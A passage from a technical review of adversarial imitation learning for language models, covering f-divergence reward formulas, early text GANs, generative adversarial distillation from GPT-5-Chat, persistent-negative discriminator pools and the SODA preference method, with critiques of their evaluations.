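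The theorem applies only to one small step. A policy trained to completion on a fixed reward, without regularization, would put all its probability on the response with the highest ratio, whichever formula from the table supplied the reward. The divergence governs training only if the discriminator is updated often enough to track the policy as it changes.

### Why $D$ is linked to two divergences

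The reward $D$ deserves a closer look because VARL, a recent method for training language models, uses it. The expected value of this reward under an ideal discriminator is connected to yet another f-divergence, named after Vincze and Le Cam:

$$\sum_y\frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q}=\sum_y\frac{(p+q)^2-4pq}{p+q}=2-4\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[D]$$

The average reward is therefore highest, at ½, when the policy matches the expert, and it falls linearly as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence grows. This equation assumes that the discriminator changes along with the policy, but the policy's gradient step holds the discriminator fixed, so a policy trained on $D$ does not follow the gradient of that divergence. Differentiating the left-hand side with the discriminator's change included shows that the reward for minimising the divergence would be $D^2$.

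In the three-response example, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence is 0.34 for the spread policy and 0.59 for the concentrated one, but $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$, which a step on the reward $D$ reduces, is nearly the same for both (0.127 and 0.128). If the discriminator is good, a developer can use the average of $D$ to monitor the Vincze–Le Cam divergence during training, but should not expect the policy updates to reduce it as directly as possible.

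The same confusion led Ghasemipour and colleagues to reject the forward KL reward, $p/q$. They argued that it offers no training signal because its average under the policy is always 1, which is true if the discriminator is updated after every change to the policy. With the discriminator fixed, though, the spread policy earns 1.47 for each good response and 0.06 for the bad one, so it can raise its average reward by giving the bad one less often.

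The replacement, FAIRL, uses the reward $-(p/q)\log(p/q)$. The average reward equals minus the forward KL, but when the discriminator is held fixed, its gradient differs from that of minus the forward KL. The reward rises with $p/q$ up to a ratio of about 0.37 and then falls. Suppose an expert splits evenly between two answers and the policy gives them 55% and 45% of the time. The reward is then about 0.09 for the answer the policy already overuses and −0.12 for the other, so the next step moves the policy further from the expert.

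### What the control experiments found

Ke and colleagues argued that imitators should minimise the reverse KL for safety. In their example, an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others. A policy that can only draw steering angles from a single bell curve of fixed width can't reproduce both. Minimising the forward KL centres the curve between them, so the car drives into the obstacle. Minimising the reverse KL makes the policy steer to one side.

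Ke and colleagues confirmed this in a problem with three actions. The expert chose two of them equally often and never the third. The learner could always choose the first, always choose the second, or follow a mixed policy that included the third. They calculated each divergence exactly. Minimizing the reverse KL led to a policy that always chose one of the expert's two actions, while minimizing the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence led to the mixed policy. The forward KL is infinite if a policy leaves out even one action the expert takes, so minimizing it favours a policy that covers all the expert's actions, even if that policy also often chooses bad ones.

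Language models are less restricted than this driver. A model can assign half the probability to each of two different answers without putting any on a mixture of them. But it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may still not match the expert closely and may put some probability on bad responses.

The evidence from larger simulations is weak. On six control tasks, Ke and colleagues' reverse-KL method scored higher than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and about the same on the other three. Their expert had only one way of doing each task, so the experiment didn't test the argument about experts with multiple habits. Both methods also got stuck during training until the researchers mixed in some of the true reward, which an imitator would not normally have.

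Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the direction of the KL explains why adversarial methods outperform behaviour cloning. Cloning uses the forward KL on actions in the expert's states, whereas AIRL uses the reverse KL on state-action pairs. To separate the effect of KL direction from that of state matching, they designed FAIRL, which combines the forward KL with state matching. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −62 on HalfCheetah, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. On Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. They concluded that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the improvement, and that their results neither support nor refute an advantage for mode-seeking.

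FAIRL is a weaker test of the paper's conclusion than it was taken to be, because its policy updates don't follow the forward KL. It probably worked because its reward still points the policy towards the expert when the two are far apart. DAgger supports the conclusion better. It uses the forward KL on actions in states that the policy itself visits, and with 32 demonstrations' worth of expert data it scored about the same as AIRL and FAIRL. The cloning baseline looks unusually poor, since its score on Walker fell from 1,804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32. Its failure on all four tasks still fits the conclusion, but the size of the gap between cloning and the other methods is unreliable.

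Actions and states don't separate as cleanly in text, because a response's tokens determine every state along the way. SFT already minimises the forward KL over whole responses, so a policy that brought this divergence to zero would match the states as well. For a language model, the adversarial method changes whose prefixes it trains on and how it weighs errors. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the forward KL between occupancy measures gives the SFT loss with greater weight on earlier tokens, because an early token is part of more prefixes.

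### Extreme ratios

The density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so it grows or shrinks quickly with length. If the expert is 10% more likely than the policy to write each token of a 200-token response, the ratio for the whole response is about 190 million. The logit is then about 19, and $D$ is less than $10^{-8}$ below 1.

The reward $p/q$ lets a single response like this dominate a training batch. GRPO doesn't solve the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Consider a group of four responses with ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 1,000. The table gives the advantages that GRPO would assign under three reward formulas:

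| Reward | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p/q$ | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Logit | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.34 | 1.71 |
| $D$ | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 |

With $p/q$ as the reward, the first three responses get almost the same advantage, and if the large ratio is a discriminator error, that error determines almost the whole update. With $D$, a response that the expert gives twice as often as the policy is still reinforced when the extreme response is in the same group. However, if a group has only two distinct ratios, every reward formula that increases with the ratio gives the same advantages, because GRPO normalizes the mean and scale of the rewards.

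The disadvantage of a bounded reward is that it flattens out. When the discriminator is nearly certain about every response, the values of $D$ differ only by tiny amounts. GRPO scales these differences back up, including any noise in them. The logit still clearly separates a slightly wrong response from a hopeless one, which is useful early in training.

Unbounded quantities have caused trouble in control tasks too. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) found that minimising f-divergences through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability. Ke and colleagues warned that the ideal $T$ for the reverse KL, $-q/p$, has no lower limit and may take exponentially many samples to estimate. Training an ordinary classifier and using its logit avoids fitting that quantity directly, and Ghasemipour and colleagues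 also restricted the logit to between −10 and 10.

### Comparisons on language models

Sun contrasted SFT with a method that minimises the reverse KL by training a discriminator on whole responses and using its logit as a reward model. Sun expected SFT-type objectives to suit closed-ended tasks and considered the alternatives as a way to get mode-seeking behaviour.

Go and colleagues ran the main early comparison of divergences on language models. They wrote down target distributions, such as "the original model's texts, restricted to those containing a certain word", and computed the ratios from the formulas, using no demonstrations or discriminator. The study therefore tests the divergences without the errors of a learned discriminator. Its thirteen tasks used GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and a T5 model capable of summarisation, all very small by current standards.

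One task required the model to include a given word. "Wikileaks" appeared in about eight of every million texts from the original model. At the start of training, the target therefore gave a text with that word 125,000 times the probability the model did, and gave zero probability to texts without it. The forward-KL reward for a text with the word was 125,000, while the Jensen–Shannon reward was about 12. The reverse KL was infinite, so it could not be used with this strict target.

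Across four such words, the forward-KL method came last, even when Go and colleagues measured the results by the forward KL. They suspected that the high variance of its rewards was the cause. Larger batches reduced the variance, but the method still lagged, so variance may not be the whole explanation. The method also lagged when the target distribution was one the model could reproduce exactly.

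On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the reverse-KL method achieved the highest sentiment score and the lowest reverse KL, but it failed to reduce the other divergences and produced less varied text. Across the experiments, reverse KL gave high scores with little diversity, while forward KL gave lower scores with more diversity. Jensen–Shannon was consistently a good compromise, and Go and colleagues recommended it as a default, though they stressed that no divergence was best for every target. Total variation did poorly when the model started close to the target, because its reward takes only two values and switches between them at the slightest difference between model and target.

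The ordering persisted as the models grew, so Go and colleagues inferred that it would hold for larger ones. But a thirteenfold increase in size is weak evidence about today's models, and they tested scaling only on the sentiment task. They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL too, where the target is the reward-tilted version of the starting model. Its tendency to reduce diversity is therefore unsurprising.

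### Searching for a better reward formula

If the formula matters this much, a computer might find a better one than theory has suggested. *f-GAIL* (2020) learned the f-divergence during training instead of fixing it in advance. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched over formulas written as computer code. They started with GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and the $\log D$ variant, and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, combine pairs of formulas into new ones. For each of 200 candidates, they trained a policy on a simplified Space Invaders game and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. The best formula was

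$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1]$$

where $\ell$ is the discriminator's logit and $\sigma$ converts it back to $D$. The reward lies between 0 and 1 like $D$, but it falls off much faster for bad behaviour. At a logit of −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random play, it is under 1% of its value at a match. GAIL's reward there is still 18% of its value at a match.

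On the game used for the search, the new formula scored 12.5% higher than GAIL. It also did better on two other simplified Atari games and on average across five simulated robots, although AIRL had a slightly higher median on the robots. The advantage depended on how the researchers regularised the discriminator. The new formula did better than GAIL in three of five settings and worse in the other two, including the one with no regularisation. Chirra and colleagues tested only games and control tasks, so whether the formula helps language models is unknown.

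They also state that the formula corresponds to no valid f-divergence and therefore lacks theoretical guarantees. Go and colleagues' theorem implies otherwise. An f-divergence needs a convex $g$, which means that $g'$ must rise with $q/p$ and the reward $-g'$ must rise with $p/q$. Any reward that rises steadily with the ratio meets this condition, and this one does. Written in terms of $t=q/p$, it is

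$$r=\frac{1}{(1+t)(1+t^2)}$$

Integrating $-r$ gives the required $g$. In the three-response example, the resulting divergence is lower for the spread policy (0.10) than for the concentrated one (0.19), so the discovered formula favors mass-covering. Of the formulas Chirra and colleagues compared, only FAIRL lacks a divergence of this kind, and it performed poorly on both sets of tasks.

AIRL and the $\log D$ variant did badly on the games for a reason unrelated to divergences. Their rewards are mostly negative, so an agent can improve its total by ending the game early. The rule that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy assumes a fixed number of steps. A language model that receives a reward for every token has the same incentive to stop early if the rewards are negative, and an incentive to keep writing if they are positive. Giving a single reward for the complete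 response avoids both problems.

### Matching averages instead of ratios

Density ratios are hard to estimate where samples are few, and a policy may not need them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, start from the observation that what we want is for the policy to do as well as the expert on an unknown reward. If the policy has the same average as the expert on every function in some class, and the true reward belongs to that class, the two must perform equally well. These averages are called moments, and the discriminator's job is to find the function on which they differ most:

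$$\min_q\max_{h\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[h]$$

Both terms are averages of $h$, which are easy to estimate when $h$ is bounded. But the forward KL's variational bound contains the average of an exponential, $\mathbb{E}_q[e^{T-1}]$, so a few rare samples can determine the estimate.

The class $\mathcal{F}$ determines which differences between the policy and the expert count. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only a function that marks the bad response in the three-response example, the concentrated policy matches the expert exactly, since both give that response 2% of the time. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function between −1 and 1, the largest difference in averages is 0.94 for the concentrated policy and 0.63 for the spread one. Each of these values is twice the corresponding total variation distance.

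Swamy and colleagues used this framework to explain when errors compound. Let $T$ now be the number of steps and $\epsilon$ the error per step that remains in the matching game. For methods that compare rewards on the policy's own trajectories, as GAIL does, the gap to the expert's performance is at most proportional to $\epsilon T$. For methods that only propose actions in the expert's states, the gap can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, the worst case of compounding error.

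If the expert can also be queried for its action in any state the policy reaches, the bound is $\epsilon H T$, where $H$ reflects how many steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. Distillation from a stronger model gives this access if the model's token probabilities are available. A mistake that the expert could correct in a few words adds little to this bound, even in a long response.

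These are worst-case bounds, and the same $\epsilon$ can be harder to reach in one setting than in another. Swamy and colleagues describe matching rewards on the policy's own trajectories as the harder problem, because the discriminator can detect differences in the states visited as well as in the actions. The guarantee also holds only if the class of functions includes the true reward. Nobody can list the features that make a good essay, so a language model's discriminator has to learn from the demonstrations which differences matter.

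## Training a language model against a discriminator

A text discriminator can be as capable as the policy it trains, but it gives the policy only a single number for each response. An image generator gets far more detailed feedback, and this difference explains much of the trouble researchers had with adversarial training on text.

### Why sampling blocks the gradient

An image generator computes the brightness of each pixel directly from its parameters. The discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel to make the image look more real, and backpropagation converts this into changes to the parameters. Tokens, however, can't change by small amounts. If the policy writes "blue", the vocabulary has no slightly adjusted version of "blue" that is closer to the expert's choice. If we hold the random draw fixed, a tiny change in the parameters nearly always produces the same token, so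 the discriminator's score stays the same and the gradient is zero.

Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of words, which avoids having to differentiate through the words themselves. Each response is discrete, but the policy's average score is a smooth function of those probabilities. Its gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r\,\nabla\log q]$, where $q$ is the policy and $r$ is the discriminator's score for the response $y$. Suppose the policy writes "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, and the discriminator scores them 0.3 and 0.7. The average score is 0.46, and moving one percentage point of probability from "blue" to "grey" raises it by 0.004. Computing this gradient requires the discriminator's scores and the policy's probabilities, but no gradient from the discriminator.

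The drawback is that the training signal is noisy. The policy receives a single score, such as 0.3, for a response of several hundred tokens, with no indication of which tokens lowered it, so training has to average over many samples to identify them.

### The first text GANs

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) say they were the first to train a generative adversarial network on sequences of discrete tokens. Their discriminator could only assess finished sequences, so to score a token in the middle of one, they had the policy complete the sequence several times from that point and averaged the discriminator's outputs. (GRPO avoids these extra completions by giving every token in a response the same advantage.) They started from a policy trained on next-token likelihood, as in SFT, and found that training became unstable if the policy took many steps for each update of the discriminator.

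In one test, the expert was a small recurrent network with random weights, so the researchers could compute its probabilities exactly. SeqGAN's sequences had an average negative log-likelihood of 8.74 under the expert, compared with 9.04 for likelihood training alone (lower is better). In another test, 70 specialists in Chinese poetry guessed whether a person had written each of 60 poems. They judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of the likelihood model's and 60% of the real ones to be human-written.

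The first test measures $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)]$, which is the reverse KL without the term for the policy's own entropy. This is a serious flaw, because a policy that always repeats the expert's most likely sequence gets the best possible score. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that the flaw is easy to exploit by lowering the sampling temperature of a likelihood-trained model, which concentrates its probability on the likeliest tokens and requires no further training. The model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4, where lower is better. The best of four published adversarial methods had scored 6.91.

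To compare models fairly at the same level of diversity, Caccia and colleagues varied each model's temperature and plotted quality against diversity. They built their own adversarial model from the best features of earlier ones and searched 300 configurations of it, but only a sixth as many of the model trained by maximum likelihood. The likelihood model still beat the adversarial ones at every level of diversity, on both artificial data and news text. The adversarial model's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so much of the apparent gain in quality probably came from a loss of variety. The best adversarial runs had the lowest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, which suggests that they did well because adversarial training changed the pretrained model very little.

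Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. That conclusion was fair for the models of the time, which were small and trained on a single dataset. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap between adversarial and likelihood training. Its model scored slightly better than a likelihood-trained model on one measure of quality and diversity, but the likelihood-trained model's samples appeared more varied on another measure.

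TextGAIL, which Wu, Li and Yu presented in 2021, addressed the weakness of the early discriminators. It used large pretrained language models, had the discriminator compare a human text with a generated one, and trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a more stable policy-gradient algorithm. Wu, Li and Yu reported better quality and diversity than with likelihood training.

### Generative adversarial distillation

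*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, is the fullest modern test. It trains small open models to learn from GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that returns only text. Without GPT-5-Chat's token probabilities, the researchers could not compute the density ratio directly, so they trained a discriminator. They called the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

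The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with one extra layer, a scalar head, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score $v(x,y)$ for the whole response. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, $y_p$ from the expert and $y_q$ from the policy, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(v(x,y_p)-v(x,y_q)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that $y_p$ is the expert's response. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the expert's response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so the discriminator doesn't have to score responses to easy and hard prompts on the same scale.

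Training begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data, during which the policy undergoes SFT on the expert's responses and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Two adversarial passes follow. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. The discriminator scores them, GRPO converts the scores into advantages, and the policy takes a step.
3. The discriminator takes a step on eight pairs, each made up of one of the policy's responses and the same expert response.

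Chi and colleagues trained five policies from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. All five were instruction-tuned models that could already hold a conversation. Training the largest took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the policy's from 1 to 10. The score is the policy's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two ratings, so 50 means the two answers were rated equally. The table shows scores and average lengths on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts.

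| Policy | Before training | SFT | GAD | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, with responses averaging 329 tokens. GAD beat SFT modestly for every policy, by about 1.5 points for the Qwen models and 0.5 for the Llama models. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8 out of 10, a score of 50.6 corresponds to a rating of about 8.2 and a score of 52.1 to about 8.7.

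The difference was clearer on three sets of prompts from other sources. SFT changed the Qwen models' scores on these by less than a point, while GAD raised them by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Human annotators also preferred GAD. They compared three GAD policies with their SFT versions and with the models before training. In almost all comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

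Chi and colleagues also found that the SFT model, despite scoring lower, shared more short word sequences with the expert than the GAD model. They suggest that SFT memorises the expert's phrasing while GAD picks up more general features of its style. In a small simulation, SFT spread a single bell curve over all the expert's habits, while GAD concentrated on some of them. One would expect this mode-seeking behaviour from GAD's reward.

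### How far to trust the scores

Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores both to evaluate the models and to choose which checkpoints to report. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest score among those whose responses had an acceptable length. Taking the best of many noisy scores biases the result upwards. If they chose the SFT checkpoints in the same way, the SFT result is also biased, but the bias is larger for whichever method's scores fluctuate more during training.

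Length is a bigger concern. The 14-billion-parameter GAD model wrote a third more than the expert, whereas every SFT model was within about 4% of the expert's length. On the LMSYS prompts, all five models wrote 11% to 36% more after GAD than before. Chi and colleagues say that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution, which is roughly true on most of the other prompts. GPT-4o had instructions to consider the level of detail, so longer answers may have scored higher for that reason alone. Human annotators may also prefer longer answers.

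The 14B model's score of 52.1 is also odd evidence of imitation, because a perfect copy of the expert, GPT-5-Chat, would score 51.7. The grader measures how good an answer seems, which is only loosely related to how closely it resembles the expert's answer.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, have since independently repeated the comparison in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the GPT-5-Chat responses that the Microsoft group had released, and used three other models as judges. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD beat SFT under the three judges by 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points for the Llama model and by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points for the Qwen model. Where the average gap was 0.1 points, SFT scored higher on two of the four sets. GAD's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size depends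 on the judge, and all three judges may favor detailed responses, as GPT-4o does.

GAD also used much more computing power than the other method. Both made three passes through the data, but GAD sampled eight responses per prompt in two of them and trained a second network of the same size. The comparison therefore can't show whether GAD is the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

### Keeping the two models in balance

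Some of GAD's design choices mattered about as much as the choice between GAD and SFT. The table shows the results on the LMSYS prompts when Chi and colleagues changed one design choice at a time.

| Change | Policy | SFT | GAD as designed | GAD with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up for the policy | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.0 |
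| Ordinary classification loss | Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 7B discriminator | Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 47.8 |
| 14B discriminator | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 |

The discriminator's feedback helps less if the policy isn't warmed up first, because the policy's outputs are then so easy to tell from the expert's. When the discriminator wasn't warmed up, the adversarial phase brought no improvement, and the result was slightly worse than SFT.

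Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the ordinary classification loss used in GAIL removed most of the gain. In theory the two losses should lead to the same policy, because their ideal scores differ only by a constant for each prompt, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. The Bradley–Terry loss presumably helps because a real discriminator has limited capacity, and with this loss it doesn't need to use any of that capacity to learn how recognisable the expert is on each prompt.

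It is surprising that a larger discriminator didn't help, since it should come closer to the ideal one. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the two models. But these are single comparisons with differences of about a point, and the 0.3-point difference in the last row could easily be noise.

### The moving target

An experiment by Chi and colleagues shows why the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained a policy with SFT, then froze it while they trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes. Next they froze the discriminator and trained the policy with it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, around four times the expert's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

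Ma and colleagues prove a result that explains this. Suppose a pair consists of responses $i$ and $j$, one from each source, and the discriminator has to decide which is the expert's. The odds in favour of $i$ are $p_iq_j$ to $p_jq_i$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of these odds, and a single formula achieves this for every pair at once:

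$$v^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so an ideal discriminator in GAD gives the logit reward. A policy-gradient step on this reward reduces the reverse KL. But the reward formula includes $q$, so the correct reward changes whenever the policy does.

Ma and colleagues use an example with two kinds of response. The expert gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the policy does the opposite. The ideal score of A then exceeds that of B by $\log 4-\log\tfrac14=\log 16\approx2.77$. This gap should shrink to 1.39 when the policy gives A half the time, and to zero when it gives A 80% of the time. If the policy overshoots to 90%, the gap should be −0.81, so that B scores higher. A frozen discriminator would keep scoring A 2.77 higher than B, and the policy would end up giving A almost every time. The same thing happened with the 1,300-token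 responses, if A stands for "long and detailed" and B for "short".

Continual training has a weakness if the discriminator is trained only on the policy's latest responses. When the policy temporarily stops showing a fault, that fault disappears from the training data. The discriminator may then stop penalising it, and the policy can return to it.

### Keeping old comparisons

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose keeping a pool of earlier comparisons, which they call persistent negatives, and drawing half of each discriminator batch from it. The policy still trains only on fresh responses. The old comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no more computation than before.

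With a pool, the ideal score becomes $\log(p/\bar q)$ plus a constant, where $\bar q$ is the average of the current policy's distribution and the pool's. In the example, suppose earlier versions of the policy gave A and B equally often. The average is then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap between the scores falls from 2.77 to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on the policy's latest change. If the policy stops changing, the pool fills with responses from that policy, so the end point is the same as without a pool.

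The example makes the idea clear, but it would have no effect under GRPO, which gives a group with only two distinct scores the same advantages however far apart those scores are. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can affect training only if it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores.

The pool also covers only about the last 16 of 748 updates, and the policy is unlikely to change much in that time at the low learning rates used here. The method may therefore help less by retraining the discriminator on faults it has stopped detecting than by giving it more varied batches, since half the comparisons come from prompts used a few steps earlier.

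The method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and set of prompts. The average gains were 1.0 to 2.0 points, about as large as GAD's own advantage over SFT. Ma and colleagues note that the comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and training runs. They trained each policy with three random seeds per method.

They also tracked how often the discriminator correctly identified the expert's response before each update. In one run with GAD, its accuracy fell below 50% six times, compared with once with the pool. Its average accuracy was 89% with GAD and 90% with the pool, far above the 50% at which training should in theory end. Some of this accuracy may come from memory, because the discriminator had seen the same expert responses in earlier passes. Even so, the policies had moved only part of the way towards the expert when training stopped, and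 a model of the same size could still easily tell them apart.

### How a KL penalty shifts the end point

Even with an ideal discriminator and unlimited training, most of these methods would not end exactly at $q=p$, because they include a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the starting model $q_0$. With the penalty, the policy-gradient step becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\left(\log\frac{p}{q}-\beta\log\frac{q}{q_0}\right)\nabla\log q\right]$$

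This is zero when the expression in the inner brackets is the same for every response. Setting it to a constant and collecting the terms in $\log q$ gives $(1+\beta)\log q=\log p+\beta\log q_0+\text{constant}$, so

$$q\;\propto\;\big(p\,q_0^{\,\beta}\big)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The policy settles on a weighted geometric average of the expert and the starting model. Suppose again that the expert gives A 80% of the time and the starting model gives it 20% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ the trained policy gives A 75.7% of the time, and with $\beta=1$ it gives A 50% of the time. GAD and the persistent-negatives method both use $\beta=0.001$, which yields 79.96%, a negligible bias. SFT on the starting model reduces the bias further. If the starting model already gives A 70% of the time, the policy reaches 79.2% even with $\beta=0.1$.

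This result differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, where the best policy is proportional to $q_0\exp(r/\beta)$ and a weak penalty lets it concentrate on the highest-reward outputs. In adversarial training, a weak penalty lets the policy get closer to the expert, because the reward fades as the policy approaches. This holds only while the discriminator keeps up with the policy. If the discriminator falls behind, the reward is in effect fixed for a while, and a penalty of 0.001 does almost nothing to restrain the policy.

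The calculation also assumes that the policy trains on the raw score. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation and applies the penalty separately. With two possible answers, the advantages stay the same size however small the gap between the scores becomes, so a penalty of 0.1 no longer stops the policy before it reaches 80%. But when the policy is close to a match, the scores differ mainly because of the discriminator's errors, and GRPO magnifies those too.

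### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

GAD's poor result without a discriminator warm-up resembles a finding in control research. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy, but later experiments found that this helped little, because the policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It bounds the gap between the expert's performance and the learner's by a sum of several errors. One depends on how far the initial policy is from the expert, and cloning reduces it. Another depends on how inaccurately the initial reward measures the expert's advantage over that policy. This error can be large when the initial reward is random, and cloning the policy does not reduce it, so training against an untrained discriminator in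 effect pushes a good policy toward random behavior.

It would help to start from the true reward, but demonstrations can't identify it. Xu and colleagues show that something weaker is enough. If the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, then

$$\log p(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total, including the bonus, that the expert can expect from state $s$ onwards. When we add this up along a trajectory, each $V$ cancels with the one from the step before, leaving only the value of the first state. The expert's log-probability therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and differs from it in the same way as the rewards that AIRL can't tell apart.

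The cloned policy approximates the expert, so its log-probability can serve as the initial reward at no extra cost. The resulting algorithm, CoPT-AIL, clones the expert once, uses one copy as the policy and the other as the reward, and then continues with adversarial training. Apart from logarithmic factors, the reward error after $K$ rounds with $N$ demonstrations is at most proportional to

$$\frac{C\,|S|\,|A|\,H^2}{K\,N}$$

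where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ measures how much more often the cloned policy visits any state than the expert does. With enough demonstrations, the bound on the overall gap is better than one that other researchers proved in 2021 for adversarial imitation without pretraining.

Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs of each. When they pretrained only the policy, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining and sometimes unstable. Learning was faster and steadier when they pretrained both.

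Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model. The bound is useless there because every prefix counts as a separate state. The practical advice may still carry over, and GAD's ablation supports it, since omitting the discriminator's warm-up hurt performance more than omitting the policy's. But GAD warms up its discriminator by training it to classify responses. Using the SFT model's log-probability instead would initially teach the policy to write shorter responses, because a response's log-probability falls with every token added.

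### Replacing the discriminator with a snapshot

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and in *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most of its benefit is available without a second model. Before training, they have the original policy answer every training prompt once. They then treat each of its answers as a bad example and the expert's answer as a good one. They argue that no one needs to check which is better, because a small model's answer is almost always worse than GPT-5-Chat's.

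After a warm-up with SFT, they train on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y^+\mid x)}{q_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y^-\mid x)}{q_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the expert's response, $y^-$ is the original policy's, and $q_0$ is the model after the warm-up. This is GAD's discriminator loss with $\beta\log(q/q_0)$ as the score, so the policy acts as its own discriminator.

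SODA trains much faster than GAD and uses less memory. Chen and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B on eight H100 processors takes about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and uses 36.6 GB of memory per processor compared with 50.4 GB. Generating SODA's bad examples takes less than an additional half hour on four processors. SODA also matched or beat GAD's scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average.

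The savings are convincing, but the scores are less so. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the Microsoft paper instead of rerunning GAD, and the two evaluations differ. SODA's outputs were generated by taking the most likely token at each step, whereas GAD's were sampled at a temperature of 0.8. L ​owering the temperature tends to raise quality but reduce variety, which is how likelihood models overtook the early text GANs. The difference in decoding could by itself explain a gap of 0.9 points. The results also omit Qwen2.5-14B, the policy with which GAD scored highest, although the description of the experiment lists it.

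In theory, SODA doesn't aim at the expert's distribution either. Chen and colleagues describe the trained policy as approximately equal to $p$. But by the result for the Bradley–Terry loss, the ideal score is $\log(p/q_{\text{orig}})$ plus a constant, where $q_{\text{orig}}$ is the original policy. Setting $\beta\log(q/q_0)$ equal to that gives

$$q\;\propto\;q_0\left(\frac{p}{q_{\text{orig}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

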